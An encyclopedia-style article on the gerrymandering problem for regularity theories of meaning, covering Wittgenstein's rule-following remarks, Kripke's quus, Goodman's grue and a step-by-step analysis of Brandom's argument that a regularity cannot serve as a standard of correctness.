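# The gerrymandering problem for regularity theories of meaning and rule-following

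## Rules, regularities and standards of correct use

The gerrymandering problem is an objection, in the philosophy of language, to theories that explain the correct use of words by regularities in how people use them. On such a theory, using the word "blue" correctly means continuing the pattern of how speakers have used it so far, and a mistake is a break in that pattern. The objection is that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns, which differ in which future uses would be correct. The name comes from politics, where a legislator can draw the boundaries of electoral districts to produce the winner he wants. Similarly, a theorist can choose the pattern so that almost any next step continues it.

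The puzzles about rules behind the objection come from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), whose *Philosophical Investigations* appeared in 1953. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American logician and philosopher Saul Kripke (1940–2022) drew from them a sceptical argument that there are no facts about what anyone means by a word. Kripke's book is the most widely discussed commentary on this part of Wittgenstein's work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) had already asked how anyone could learn a language if speaking it were a matter of obeying rules. Robert Brandom, Sellars's younger colleague at the University of Pittsburgh, made gerrymandering a central objection to regularity theories in *Making It Explicit* (1994). According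 to Heath's *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, Brandom's larger aim in the book is to base the theory of meaning on social practice and its norms rather than on representation.

### The pupil who was told to add 2

Section 185 of the *Philosophical Investigations* describes a pupil who, by the usual tests, has mastered the natural numbers. His teacher trains him to write out series in response to orders of the form "+n", so that for "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6, .... The teacher checks his work up to 1000. When the teacher then asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

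When the teacher protests, the pupil does not understand why, because he thought this was how he had to do it. He may point to the series and say, "But I did go on in the same way." Repeating the old examples does not help, because he accepts all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this person naturally understands the order as we would understand the order "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to ...", just as someone might naturally react to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

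Nearly everyone will say that the pupil has made a mistake, and the later arguments don't require anyone to deny it. But it is hard to say what makes it a mistake. The examples do not settle the matter, since they stop at 1000. One could appeal to what the teacher meant, which was that the pupil should write 1002, but he was presumably not thinking of that step when he gave the order, and he was certainly not thinking of 1868 after 1866, 100036 after 100034, and so on without end. He may reply that he meant something general, that the pupil should always write the next number but one, and that all the particular steps follow from this. But that reply gives the pupil a second sentence to follow, and the two can disagree about what it requires at 1000 just as they disagreed about the first.

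The teacher can also say that, if someone had asked him beforehand what comes after 1000, he would have answered "1002". Wittgenstein does not doubt this, and compares it with saying that one would have jumped into the water if somebody had fallen in. But this is a claim about what the teacher would have done, and it would take a further argument to show what the pupil should do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws an analogy between following a rule and meaning something by a word. If someone is following the rule "add 2", then after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule and continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. If someone means blue by "blue", then applying the word to an American postbox accords with that meaning and applying it to a ripe tomato does not. In both cases, the rule or meaning divides an open-ended range of performances into correct and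 incorrect, including performances nobody has yet considered. So an argument that there is no fact about which rule a person is following may also show that there is no fact about what the person means. Philosophers dispute whether calling a use "correct" also implies that the speaker *ought* to use the word that way, but almost all of them accept the weaker point that meaningful words have conditions of correct application.

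### Conforming to a rule and following it

A person conforms to a rule when he does what it requires, for whatever reason. Following a rule also requires being guided by it, which mere conformity does not. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following I*, characterises rule-following as a cluster of cases in which people seem both guided and "normatively" constrained by something general in performing particular actions. A child who copies the numerals 2, 4, 6, 8 off a row of house doors conforms to the rule "add 2" without following it.

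Wittgenstein imagines two members of a tribe that has no games sitting at a chessboard and happening to go through the moves of a game of chess. An onlooker from elsewhere would say that they were playing chess. Wittgenstein then supposes that they yell and stamp their feet instead, in a sequence that conforms to the rules of chess under some suitable translation, and asks what right anyone would have to call this a game. With enough freedom in choosing the translation, one could find chess in a great many things.

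A person can also follow a rule without conforming to it. A bookkeeper who carries a 1 instead of a 2 while adding a column of figures is following the rules of addition, but she fails to conform to them at that step. Her total therefore counts as a mistake in addition and not as a correct result in some other procedure. The pupil at 1004 has the impression that he is following the rule, but that impression does not settle whether he is. In section 202 Wittgenstein says that to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey it; otherwise there would be no difference between getting it right and seeming to oneself to get it right.

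Both points rest on a distinction between what people do and what it is correct for them to do. Wittgenstein illustrates it with a machine. An engineer can use a drawing to show how a machine's parts move, and in the drawing the movement looks fixed in advance. The actual machine may bend, lose a part or melt. We then say that the machine has gone wrong, not that the drawing was a false prediction, because we were using the drawing to lay down how the machine is *supposed* to move. A norm, or standard, in the sense used here, is whatever makes a performance correct or incorrect, whether or not anybody performs accordingly. A theory of norms has to allow for differences between what people do and what is correct.

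### Regulism and the regress of rules

On one natural account, a norm is an explicit rule or principle for what to do, such as those in the laws of chess or a highway code. This account leaves room for mistakes, because what people do can differ from what the rule requires. Brandom calls the view that every norm is of this kind "regulism".

The argument against regulism begins from the fact that somebody has to apply a rule to each case, and can do so wrongly, as the pupil does. So there is a standard for applying the rule as well as the standard that the rule states. If every standard is an explicit rule, then the standard for applying the first rule is a second rule, which says how to apply the first. The second rule can also be misapplied, so there must be a third, and so on without end. The regulist never reaches a correct application, because the correctness of each one depends on the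 correctness of the next. Therefore, if any performance is correct, some standards are not explicit rules.

Wittgenstein calls the extra rules "interpretations", a word he reserves for replacing one expression of a rule with another. In section 198 of the *Philosophical Investigations* he writes that "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". In section 201 he presents the paradox that if every course of action can be made out, on some interpretation, to accord with the rule, then it can equally be made out to conflict with it, and there is neither accord nor conflict. Kripke took this paradox to be the central problem of the book. Brandom emphasizes the passage directly after it, where Wittgenstein traces the paradox to a misunderstanding and concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", one that people exhibit in what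 they do from case to case. Brandom calls what they exhibit a norm implicit in practice, which people observe and apply without having stated it as a rule.

In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Sellars arrives at a regress from a different starting point, the learning of a first language. He opens with the plausible-sounding thesis that a language is a system of expressions whose use is subject to rules, so that learning the language is learning to obey those rules. As it stands, he says, this thesis faces "an obvious and devastating refutation". A rule about how to use a word is itself a sentence in a metalanguage, a language for talking about that word. To obey the rule in the full sense, doing what it requires because the rule requires it, the learner must already understand the metalanguage. By the same thesis, the learner must first have learnt to obey the metalanguage's rules,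 which requires a meta-metalanguage, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to learn a language.

Taken alone, Sellars's version of the regress can be stopped in a way that Wittgenstein's cannot. An English speaker can learn French from rules written in English, and the regress about learning would end if there were some language that nobody had to learn. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, later proposed such a language, an innate "language of thought". But if its expressions have correct and incorrect uses, something must make those uses correct or incorrect, and if that were another rule, the regress about application would start again. Fodor's answer was that a creature with such a language works in the right way because of how it is built, which already replaces rules with something more like a reliable habit.

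Brandom compares the regress with a much older one, about inference. In 1895 the journal *Mind* printed a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and by profession a mathematician. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* the Tortoise accepts two premises taken from Euclid:

(A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.

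(B) In a certain triangle, two of the sides are each equal to some third length.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z) that these two sides are equal to one another. The Tortoise asks what obliges him to. Achilles answers that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write that down as a further premise, C, and then accepts A, B and C but still not Z. Achilles says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and he adds this to his notebook as D, followed by E. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full, and by the Tortoise's count they have written down a thousand and one steps.

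C and D are both true, and the Tortoise grants each as soon as Achilles writes it down. But he never *infers* Z, and accepting more premises cannot substitute for inferring it. Someone who reasons from A and B to Z treats the premises as licensing the conclusion, and this know-how may never appear among the premises. Brandom thinks the same is true of rules generally. Writing a norm down as a principle helps only people who can already tell, in practice, what counts as acting on it.

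The regress argument rules out the view that every norm is an explicit rule. It allows that some norms are explicit, as in chess, where players consult a rule book, and that people can put into words a norm that was previously only implicit. A regulist who replies that the chain ends with a rule that people just know how to apply has conceded the point, since the difference between applying that last rule correctly and incorrectly is then a norm that no rule states.

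### The simple regularity theory

If some norms are implicit in what people do, the obvious next question is what it is for a norm to be *in* what people do. The plainest answer is that it is there as a regularity. Sellars considers this as a first repair to his thesis: put "conform" where the thesis had "obey". To obey a rule that calls for doing A in circumstances C, a person has to have some grasp of the rule and act on it. To conform to it he has only to do A when the circumstances are C, however he comes to do so. He may never have had the thought that A is the thing to do in C, and may have no words for A or for C. Learning a language would then be coming to conform to its rules, and for that the learner needs no metalanguage. (Sellars himself does not stop at this repair, and goes on to look for something between merely conforming to a rule and obeying it.)

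Brandom's name for the general view is regularism, or the simple regularity theory. To state it exactly takes two terms. A *pattern* is a function that assigns a performance to every circumstance in some range, including circumstances that have not yet come up. "Add 2" is a pattern in this sense: it assigns to each number n the number n + 2. A *regularity* is a pattern that some given body of behaviour in fact fits. Now take a practice, and let f be the regularity in the practitioners' behaviour. According to the simple regularity theory:

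A performance p in circumstances c is correct if p = f(c), and it is a mistake if p ≠ f(c).

The theory sets no further condition on what goes on in the practitioners' heads. They need not be able to state f, understand a statement of it, or be trying to comply with it. Only the theorist, who describes the pattern from outside, needs a language to describe it in. The theory escapes the regress because the practitioners consult no rule that they could misapply.

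The regularity theory has other advantages too. An observer can record regularities without using words such as "correct" or "ought", so the theory seems able to explain norms in terms a natural scientist could accept. It applies easily to small children, who can talk long before they can follow an explanation of how to talk. It also seems to allow for error, since someone can depart from a regularity on a particular occasion.

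Several of Wittgenstein's remarks can look like support for a regularity theory. He says that a person who goes by a signpost has been trained to react to it in a particular way and now does so. When justifications run out, he says, "This is simply what I do", and he describes himself as obeying the rule "blindly". In section 207 he imagines people who seem to talk as they go about their business, and whose activities fall into confusion if someone gags them, but whose sounds have no regular connection with their actions. He says there is not enough regularity there for us to call it language. Elsewhere he describes a man who draws one line by running a pair of compasses along another, opening and closing them with apparent care but in no order that an onlooker could learn. The man seems guided by the first line, but Wittgenstein is still inclined to say that it is not a rule.

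These cases make regularity a necessary condition for there being rules or a language, but the simple regularity theory claims more than that. Wittgenstein also considers the stronger claim. He says that training connects the signpost with what people do, and an objector replies that this explains only how we came to go by signposts, not what going by one consists in. Wittgenstein answers by appealing to a regular use, a custom. In section 208 he asks whether he is defining "rule" by means of "regularity". He responds by describing how he would teach someone the words "regular" and "same" through examples and practice, with expressions of agreement and rejection, but he doesn't say yes or no. The learner has to pick up what counts as going on in the same way, which is exactly what the pupil and his teacher disagree about.

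The simple regularity theory is defined in terms of *the* regularity in the practitioners' behaviour, but the same behaviour can fit more than one. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both the function n + 2 and the function that gives n + 2 below 1000, n + 4 from there to 2000, and n + 6 after that. Writing 1004 after 1000 is a mistake under the first function but correct under the second.

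## Why finite behaviour fits infinitely many patterns

The pupil's series may look like a trick that better examples would prevent. A little algebra shows that no finite set of examples would. Take the series 2, 4, 6, 8, and let n be a term's place in it. The expected pattern is 2n, but the four terms also fit every function of the form

f(n) = 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4),

whatever number c is. At n = 1 the factor (n − 1) is zero, so everything after the plus sign vanishes and f(1) = 2. The same happens at n = 2, 3 and 4, where one of the other factors is zero. At n = 5 the factors are 4, 3, 2 and 1, their product is 24, and f(5) = 10 + 24c. So anyone who wants the fifth term to be some number r can have it by setting c = (r − 10)/24.

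| c | Terms 1 to 4 | Term 5 | Term 6 | Term 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 1/24 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 11 | 17 | 29 |
| −1/24 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 9 | 7 | −1 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 34 | 132 | 374 |

If r is a whole number, all the later terms are whole numbers too, because 24 divides the product of any four consecutive whole numbers.

A fifth example helps less than one might hope. If the next term turns out to be 10, that eliminates every value of c except 0. But the five terms now fit 2n + d(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) for every number d, and d = (r − 12)/120 makes r the sixth term. However long the series gets, one more factor for each new term restores the whole family. The pupil had written 501 terms when he reached 1000, and a polynomial with 501 factors fits all of them and gives 1004 next. (After that it gives 2008, where the pupil wrote 1008, so his own pattern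 is yet another one that fits.)

Polynomials are only a convenient way to write such patterns down, since a pattern need not have a short formula. Suppose someone has acted in finitely many circumstances. For any new circumstance and any possible performance in it, some function matches everything the person has done so far and assigns that performance to the new circumstance. If infinitely many circumstances remain, and at least two performances are possible in each, infinitely many patterns fit the person's behaviour so far.

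### Counting the patterns in a finite case

The problem arises even when the number of possible patterns is finite. For example, a clerk might sort cards into "yes" and "no", where each card has four digits and each digit is 0 or 1. There are 16 different cards, and a pattern assigns "yes" or "no" to every card, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns.

An observer watches the clerk sort ten different cards. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining patterns, so after ten cards 2⁶ = 64 are left. On any one of the six cards still to come, 32 give "yes" and 32 give "no". Suppose the clerk has so far answered "yes" exactly when the card had an odd number of 1s. The 64 patterns include that one, and also one that gives the same answers on the ten sorted cards but the opposite answers on the other six. Even after fifteen cards, two patterns are left, one giving "yes" on the sixteenth card and the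 other "no".

The 64 patterns need not be equally likely. An observer may think the clerk is far more likely to be looking for an odd number of 1s than doing any of the other 63 things, and she may well be right. But his ten answers are not her reason for thinking so, since they fit all 64 patterns equally well.

Once the clerk has sorted all sixteen cards, only one pattern fits, but there are no new cards left to apply it to. Even the claim that only one pattern fits depends on a decision about what counts as the same circumstance. If the day of the week can matter, then the card 0110 on Tuesday is a new case even though he sorted 0110 on Monday, and if he changes his answer, he may be continuing a pattern in which the day makes a difference. The same problem always arises with words, because every occasion for using a word differs in some way from every earlier one, and someone has to say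 which differences matter.

### Regular and irregular

So "irregular" has no definite sense until someone specifies a pattern, just as "to the left" has none without a point of view. Relative to the pupil's own pattern, 1002 would be the irregular step after 1000. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, quotes Brandom as saying that there is "simply no such thing as *the* pattern or regularity" in a stretch of past behaviour by which to judge whether a new performance is regular.

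Wittgenstein describes people whose sounds are too irregular to be a language, and a man who uses compasses to draw a second line from a first in no order that anyone could learn. Their behaviour still fits infinitely many patterns, as every finite stretch of behaviour does, and some function connects the man's second line with his first. Wittgenstein's remarks still make good sense if an onlooker considers only patterns of a restricted class, roughly those that a person could pick up from examples. The man's behaviour fits none of those. The restriction comes from what people are able to learn, not from the lines on the paper.

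### Plus and quus

Kripke's example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* applies the same reasoning to a word that everybody takes himself to understand. Jones has used "plus" and "+" many times, but always with numbers smaller than 57. (Some number must play this role for any real person, who has done only finitely many sums.) Somebody now asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers "125". A sceptic suggests that, as Jones used "+" in the past, the answer should have been "5". Perhaps he meant a function that Kripke calls "quus", or quaddition:

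x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

For 20 and 30 both functions give 50, and for 56 and 56 both give 112. For 68 and 57 the condition in the first line fails, so the second line applies and 68 quus 57 is 5. Every answer Jones has given fits both functions.

In *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, Miller distinguishes two ways in which "125" seems the correct answer to "68 + 57". It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It is metalinguistically correct if the sign "+", as Jones uses it, denotes the function that gives sums. The sceptic challenges only the metalinguistic claim. He also allows that Jones remembers perfectly what he did and thought. If Jones still cannot name a fact that made addition the function he meant, forgetting cannot be the reason, and the sceptic concludes that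 there was no such fact.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke asks only about past meaning because a person who uses language at all cannot coherently doubt that "plus", as he now uses it, denotes plus. But if nothing made it the case yesterday that Jones meant addition, nothing about him today can either, since today's use will soon be part of the same finite record.

Jones will probably object that he learnt addition as a procedure, not from a list of answers. He learnt to count out one heap, count out another, push them together and count the result. The sceptic can ask the same question about "count", so the regress of rules arises again. Jones has counted only finitely many heaps, and his counting so far fits both the ordinary operation and one that gives the ordinary result for small heaps and 5 for some larger ones.

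Kripke's challenge is broader than the gerrymandering problem. As Miller explains, the sceptic lets Jones appeal to anything in his behaviour, dispositions or mental history, and to the behaviour and dispositions of other speakers. Past behaviour is only the first candidate the sceptic rejects. Kripke discusses dispositions at greater length, and they raise difficulties of their own. A simple regularity theory relies on behaviour alone, so if behaviour does not favour addition over quaddition, the theory provides no single function by which "5" counts as a mistake.

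### Green and grue

Arithmetic may seem a special case, since numbers go on for ever and nobody reaches the end of them. An older example, from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), uses the colour of emeralds. Choose a time t in the future, say the first moment of 2030. Then:

A thing is *grue* if and only if either someone examines it before t and it is green, or nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

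Every emerald examined so far is green and, by this definition, also grue. An emerald first examined in 2031 will be grue only if it is blue. Chow, who has collected Goodman's definitions on a web page, quotes a later remark in which Goodman corrects the common belief that a grue thing must turn from green to blue to remain grue. Other writers do define the word by a thing's colour at a given time, green before t and blue afterwards, and Goodman thought that much the same riddle arises on either reading.

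A speaker has applied the word "green" to limes, lawns and emeralds, and has withheld it from the sky and from ripe tomatoes. Her use fits the pattern of calling a thing "green" when it is green, but it also fits the pattern of calling a thing "green" when it is grue. The cases where she withheld the word don't rule out either pattern, because everything she has examined and found not to be green is also not grue. The two patterns differ only over things that nobody examines before 2030.

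Such examples need not involve dates. Kripke invents the word *tabair*, which applies to chairs at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to tables everywhere else. Someone who has never stood at the base of the tower has used "table" in a way that fits both tables and tabairs. Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, points out that the problem also arises for "Ouch!" and "Goodbye!", which have meanings but not the kind of content that can be true of things. Suppose a person has said "Goodbye!" on parting from friends, neighbours and shopkeepers, and has never met a bishop. His behaviour fits the pattern of saying it on every parting, and also the pattern of saying it on every parting except from a bishop.

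### Are the bent patterns artificial?

Most people find these alternatives visibly contrived. Quus has an "otherwise" clause and grue has a date in it, while addition and green have neither. Patterns like quus and grue can be called *bent*, and the natural proposal is to disregard bent patterns unless there is positive evidence for one.

Goodman's answer is that which pattern looks bent depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Give grue a partner, *bleen*, which applies to blue things if someone examines them before t and to green things if nobody does. Starting from green and blue, the definitions are:

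grue = green if examined before t, blue if not
bleen = blue if examined before t, green if not

Starting from grue and bleen, they are:

green = grue if examined before t, bleen if not
blue = bleen if examined before t, grue if not

Every green thing meets the definition of green, because it is grue if someone examines it before t and bleen if nobody does. Conversely, a grue thing that someone examines before t is green, and so is a bleen thing that nobody examines before t. Both pairs of definitions therefore have the same form. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would think of "green" as the contrived word with a date in its definition.

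Addition can be defined in terms of quus with the help of a second operation, just as green can be defined in terms of grue with the help of bleen. Quus alone is not enough, because it gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more, and the sum of 68 and 57 can't be recovered from that 5. The second operation gives 5 when both numbers are less than 57 and their sum otherwise. Addition then agrees with quus when both numbers are less than 57 and with the second operation in all other cases. For someone who began with these two operations, addition would be the one whose definition changes at 57.

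Although the definitions are symmetrical, green and grue may differ in other ways. One can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date, whereas seeing that it is grue seems to require a calendar. Up to t, however, a speaker who goes by looks alone will apply "grue" without mistakes. After t she would need a calendar only if switching to blue things did not come naturally to her, and the pupil at 1000 found his own switch natural. A better reply is that the colour of a stone is connected with the wavelengths of light it reflects, and so with spectrometers, pigments and the chemistry of chromium. Anyone who describes emeralds as grue has to adjust the descriptions of all these things too if the new vocabulary is to be as convenient as the old, and after enough adjustments it becomes doubtful whether the two descriptions still differ about the facts.

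That may be a good reason not to expect blue emeralds in 2031. It is less useful against a sceptic about meaning, who can also ask what fixes the meanings of "wavelength" and "chromium", since people have used those words only finitely many times.

Some correct patterns are also bent. In the Gregorian calendar, every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a year divisible by 100 is one only if it is also divisible by 400. From 1904 to 2096 the exception never takes effect, since 2000 is divisible by 400. Somebody who lived through that whole period would see a leap year every four years and would wrongly expect another in 2100. The extra clause in the rule looks like the kind of thing that, according to the objection, we should disregard.

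Objecting that a pattern is artificial therefore requires some way of ranking patterns, whether by simplicity, by *entrenchment* (roughly, how much people have already relied on a word in making predictions) or by how closely they follow natural divisions in the world. Such a ranking may be defensible, but it would add something to the simple regularity theory, which was meant to derive the standard from behaviour alone.

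### Expectation, meaning and obligation

These examples raise three questions that are easy to confuse: which pattern to expect in future, which pattern a speaker meant, and which pattern the speaker ought to continue.

Goodman assumed that "green" and "grue" both have definite meanings, and asked why past emeralds give us reason to expect the next one to be green rather than grue. Hacking (1993), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'*, notes that Kripke saw both the resemblance to his own problem and the difference. Kripke asks who is to say that he did not mean grue by "green" in the past, so that he should now call the sky "green" and not the grass. (This requires the version of grue that concerns the colour a thing has at a time, since people have already observed the sky.) Someone could be certain what colour the grass will be tomorrow and still face Kripke's question about what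 to call it.

Knowing what a speaker will say does not settle what he means either. People who know Jones expect him to answer "125", but he would give that answer if he meant addition and added correctly or if he meant quaddition and made a mistake. Knowing that Jones means addition is also not enough to predict his answer with confidence, because late at night he may forget to carry and write "115".

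What Jones meant also doesn't settle what he ought to do now. Suppose we discovered that he had meant quaddition all along. Then "5" would accord with his past use of "+", and he should give that answer if he intends to keep using the sign in the same way. But he may have good reasons to change how he uses it, particularly if he keeps accounts and needs to add figures correctly. Similarly, suppose the pupil understood the order differently from his teacher and meant to write 1004. His teacher can still hold that he ought to write 1002, since that continues the series the class is learning.

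Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare divide Kripke's paradox in a similar way. Its "projective aspect" concerns how a speaker's earlier grasp of "green" could determine which of infinitely many objects the word applies to today. Its "normative aspect" concerns how that grasp could justify using the word one way and not another. Kripke wants a single fact to explain both, so whatever makes it the case that Jones meant addition must also show why he is justified in answering "125".

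Reiland argues that this requirement is reasonable for words but not for every kind of mental representation. People normally use a word with its meaning intentionally, so an account of that meaning should explain what guides them in using it. But acting intentionally requires already being able to represent things, so the most basic representing cannot be a guided intentional action. A theory might therefore explain why a creature's thought is about tables and not tabairs without explaining what guides a speaker in using the word "table". Reiland thinks that philosophers who reject Kripke's requirement have often had such basic thoughts in mind, and that their arguments do not automatically carry over to language.

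What we expect people to do differs most plainly from what they ought to do when they keep making the same mistake. A proofreader who has found "seperate" eleven times in a manuscript expects to find it on the next page, but she will still correct it. The pattern that best predicts what the author will write next includes the misspelling. A regularity theorist who uses predictive success to pick out one pattern therefore still has to explain why that pattern should be the standard of correctness.

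## Brandom's argument that a regularity cannot be a standard

Brandom's argument against the simple regularity theory takes up only a few pages of the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (26 to 30), but much of the book depends on it. As Heath explains in *Brandom on the sources of normativity*, Brandom wants the concept of a social norm to be a primitive, something that a theory of meaning can start from. If being correct were only a matter of fitting a regularity, a theorist could define norms in terms of behaviour and would have no need of such a primitive. (Heath nevertheless counts the chapter among the least satisfactory parts of the book.)

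Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. According to the simple regularity theory, a performance is incorrect if and only if it is irregular.
2. Any set of performances exhibits many regularities, which agree about the performances in the set and disagree about some others.
3. A performance is irregular only relative to a particular regularity.
4. So the theorist has to privilege some of these regularities over the rest.
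5. To privilege a regularity is to say that people ought to continue it.
6. So the theorist has relied on the distinction between what people do and what they ought to do, which the theory was supposed to explain. He has postponed the question of what that distinction is, not answered it.

### Does the theorist have to choose?

Premise 1 only restates the theory, but it leaves open which performances the regularity has to fit. If it has to fit everything people ever do, including the performance under assessment, that performance cannot be irregular and nobody ever makes a mistake. If it has to fit only what they did earlier, a new performance can depart from it, but the earlier ones are all correct by definition, so a bookkeeper's error last March would be part of the standard for this March.

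To avoid both results, a theorist could allow a regularity to have exceptions, so that the standard is a pattern that fits nearly everything people have done. But then more patterns qualify. The clerk sorting sixteen cards into "yes" and "no" has given ten answers, and 64 patterns fit all ten. Allowing one exception adds another 640, because any of the ten answers could be the exception, and for each there are 64 ways to sort the six remaining cards. Each answer the clerk has given is a mistake according to 64 of these 704 patterns and correct according to the other 640.

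Premise 2 follows from the algebra of the pupil's series, unless "regularity" has a narrower sense. The word might apply only to natural patterns, in which case quaddition would not be a regularity. But that restriction is itself a proposal about which patterns to privilege, and it needs an account of naturalness.

Premise 3 has one exception. If the clerk sorts the card 0110 into "yes" in the morning and "no" in the afternoon, no function from cards to answers fits both. Provided that the correct answer depends only on the card, he has broken every pattern, and no one has to choose a pattern to see it. This is not enough for the regularity theorist, who can tell that the two answers conflict but not which of them was the mistake. If the clerk sorts a card only once, the theorist cannot tell whether that answer was a mistake at all.

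A theorist might accept the first three premises but refuse to privilege any regularity. He could say only that 1004 is correct relative to one regularity and incorrect relative to another. But then the teacher has no more reason to correct the pupil than the pupil has to correct the teacher. Alternatively, he could call a new performance correct if it continues every regularity in the earlier behaviour, and incorrect if it continues none. But any new performance will continue some of these regularities and break others, so none will be correct or incorrect.

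So step 4 holds, but it does not require the theorist to arrive at exactly one pattern. Competent speakers disagree about whether some turquoise tiles are blue, and a theory is no worse for leaving those cases open. If a theorist could narrow the clerk's 64 patterns to a group that all give "yes" on the eleventh card, he would have a standard for that card even if the patterns in the group differed on the other five.

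### From picking out a pattern to saying that people ought to continue it

Premise 5 is the weakest step. Brandom goes directly from the claim that some regularities must be picked out to the claim that they must be picked out *as* the ones that people ought to continue. But one can usually pick something out without making a judgement of that kind. A chemist who identifies water with H₂O picks out one kind of molecule from millions of others, and she can say which kind she means without using the word "water". A regularity theorist could try something similar:

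A performance p in circumstances c is correct if and only if p = f(c), where f is the pattern that fits earlier behaviour and has feature N.

Here N is a feature that one can describe without words such as "correct" or "ought". For example, f might be the pattern that speakers are disposed to continue, the simplest pattern, or the one that some mechanism in them evolved to produce. If the theory is true, f is the standard, but the theorist can say which pattern f is without assuming that it is the standard.

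In Brandom's defense, his target is the *simple* regularity theory, which names no feature N. He doesn't need premise 5 against that theory, but his objection is then only that the theorist needs some way to select a pattern and hasn't provided one.

Brandom has a more general reason for suspicion. In *Implicit Norms*, a defence of Brandom's account, Salis (2019) reports Brandom's view that every attempt to explain norms in non-normative terms either leaves no room for error or draws on "some already normative raw materials". Premise 5 amounts to the second charge, made before anyone has proposed a particular N. The charge may turn out to be true of every N that anyone proposes, but using it as a premise assumes what the regularity theorist denies.

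A better argument for the premise applies the gerrymandering problem to N itself. A feature that selects one pattern from those that fit someone's behaviour is in effect a function from bodies of behaviour to patterns, and there are many such functions. Given the pupil's first 501 numbers, one function yields "add 2" and another yields the pattern that continues with 1004. If the theorist prefers the first function because it gives the *right* pattern, he seems to have relied on a norm after all.

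The regularity theorist can answer that he uses his knowledge of right answers as evidence. Chemists needed samples they already knew to be water before they could find out what water is, but it does not follow that being water is part of what makes something H₂O. Likewise, he can test a proposed N against cases where everybody agrees about what is correct, without making anybody's judgement of correctness part of N. Someone who thinks norms differ from chemical substances in this respect has to explain why, probably by arguing that a description of what is the case can never amount to a claim about what someone ought to do. But that is a general thesis about "ought" and does not depend on how many patterns fit a stretch of behaviour.

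Without premise 5, the argument shows that fitting past behaviour is not enough to make a pattern the standard. This refutes the simple regularity theory, which relies on fit alone. The argument leaves open whether a norm could be a regularity with some further non-normative feature, and one would have to examine each proposed feature separately. The best known proposal is the speaker's dispositions. Hattiangadi thinks Brandom dismisses it too quickly, and steps 1 to 4 give no reason to dismiss it.

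### Selection and normativity

The argument above combines two independent objections. The *selection* objection is that the behaviour does not determine which of its many regularities is the standard. The *normativity* objection is that even if the behaviour exhibited only one regularity, that regularity would not distinguish what people do from what they ought to do.

Suppose that everyone who gets off a certain morning train leaves the station by the north exit, because the walk from the south exit is longer. Suppose also that some fact settles that the regularity is "leave by the north exit" and not one of its gerrymandered alternatives. A passenger who leaves by the south exit one morning departs from the regularity but does not make a mistake. An author who has written "seperate" throughout her manuscript makes a mistake when she writes it again, although she is continuing a regularity.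 Departing from a regularity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for making a mistake, even when nobody disputes what the regularity is.

The passengers also show that one could answer the selection objection and still face the normativity objection. The pupil who was told to add 2 shows the reverse. He agrees that he *ought* to go on in the same way, and protests that he did. He and his teacher accept the same "ought", but it does not determine whether he should write 1002 or 1004.

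Steps 1 to 4 of Brandom's argument concern which regularity to choose, while the conclusion concerns the difference between what people do and what they ought to do. Premise 5 connects the two. If it fails, the selection objection and the normativity objection need separate arguments and separate answers. A theorist who found a feature N that favoured addition over quaddition would answer the selection objection, but would still have to show that departing from the pattern with N is a mistake. Writers on Brandom do not always keep the two objections apart. Salis, for instance, first objects that identifying norms with regularities loses the distinction between what we do and what we ought to do, then points out that any sequence of behaviour conforms to a potentially infinite number of norms. The second point does not support the first, which would hold just as well if the sequence conformed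 to only one norm.

What the normativity objection requires of a standard depends on what "ought" means. Some philosophers deny that correct use involves any obligation, and hold that a standard only has to divide performances into correct and incorrect ones. The objection still has force on this modest view. A single regularity does divide performances into those that match it and those that don't, but the passenger's choice of exit is not incorrect in any sense. The regularity theorist will probably reply that leaving by the north exit is a mere habit, whereas people criticise those who misuse words. This reply is reasonable, but it adds criticism to the simple theory, and Brandom discusses theories that appeal to criticism separately.

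### The regularity of everything in nature

Another reason for the normativity objection comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). A former pupil compiled Kant's *Logic*, a handbook, from Kant's notes in 1800. Its *Introduction* begins with the claim that everything in nature, living or lifeless, takes place according to rules. Water falls according to the laws of gravity, and fish and birds also move according to rules. Kant says there is "no absence of rules anywhere", even if we do not always know what the rules are.

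If a norm were simply a regularity, everything that behaves regularly would be subject to norms. Let f be the law of falling bodies. By the simple regularity theory's formula, a stone dropped down a well falls *correctly*, since it does what f assigns to it. The regularity theorist can avoid this result by restricting the formula to members of a practice, but must then explain what makes something a member. The obvious answer is that members are subject to norms, but the theorist cannot presuppose norms.

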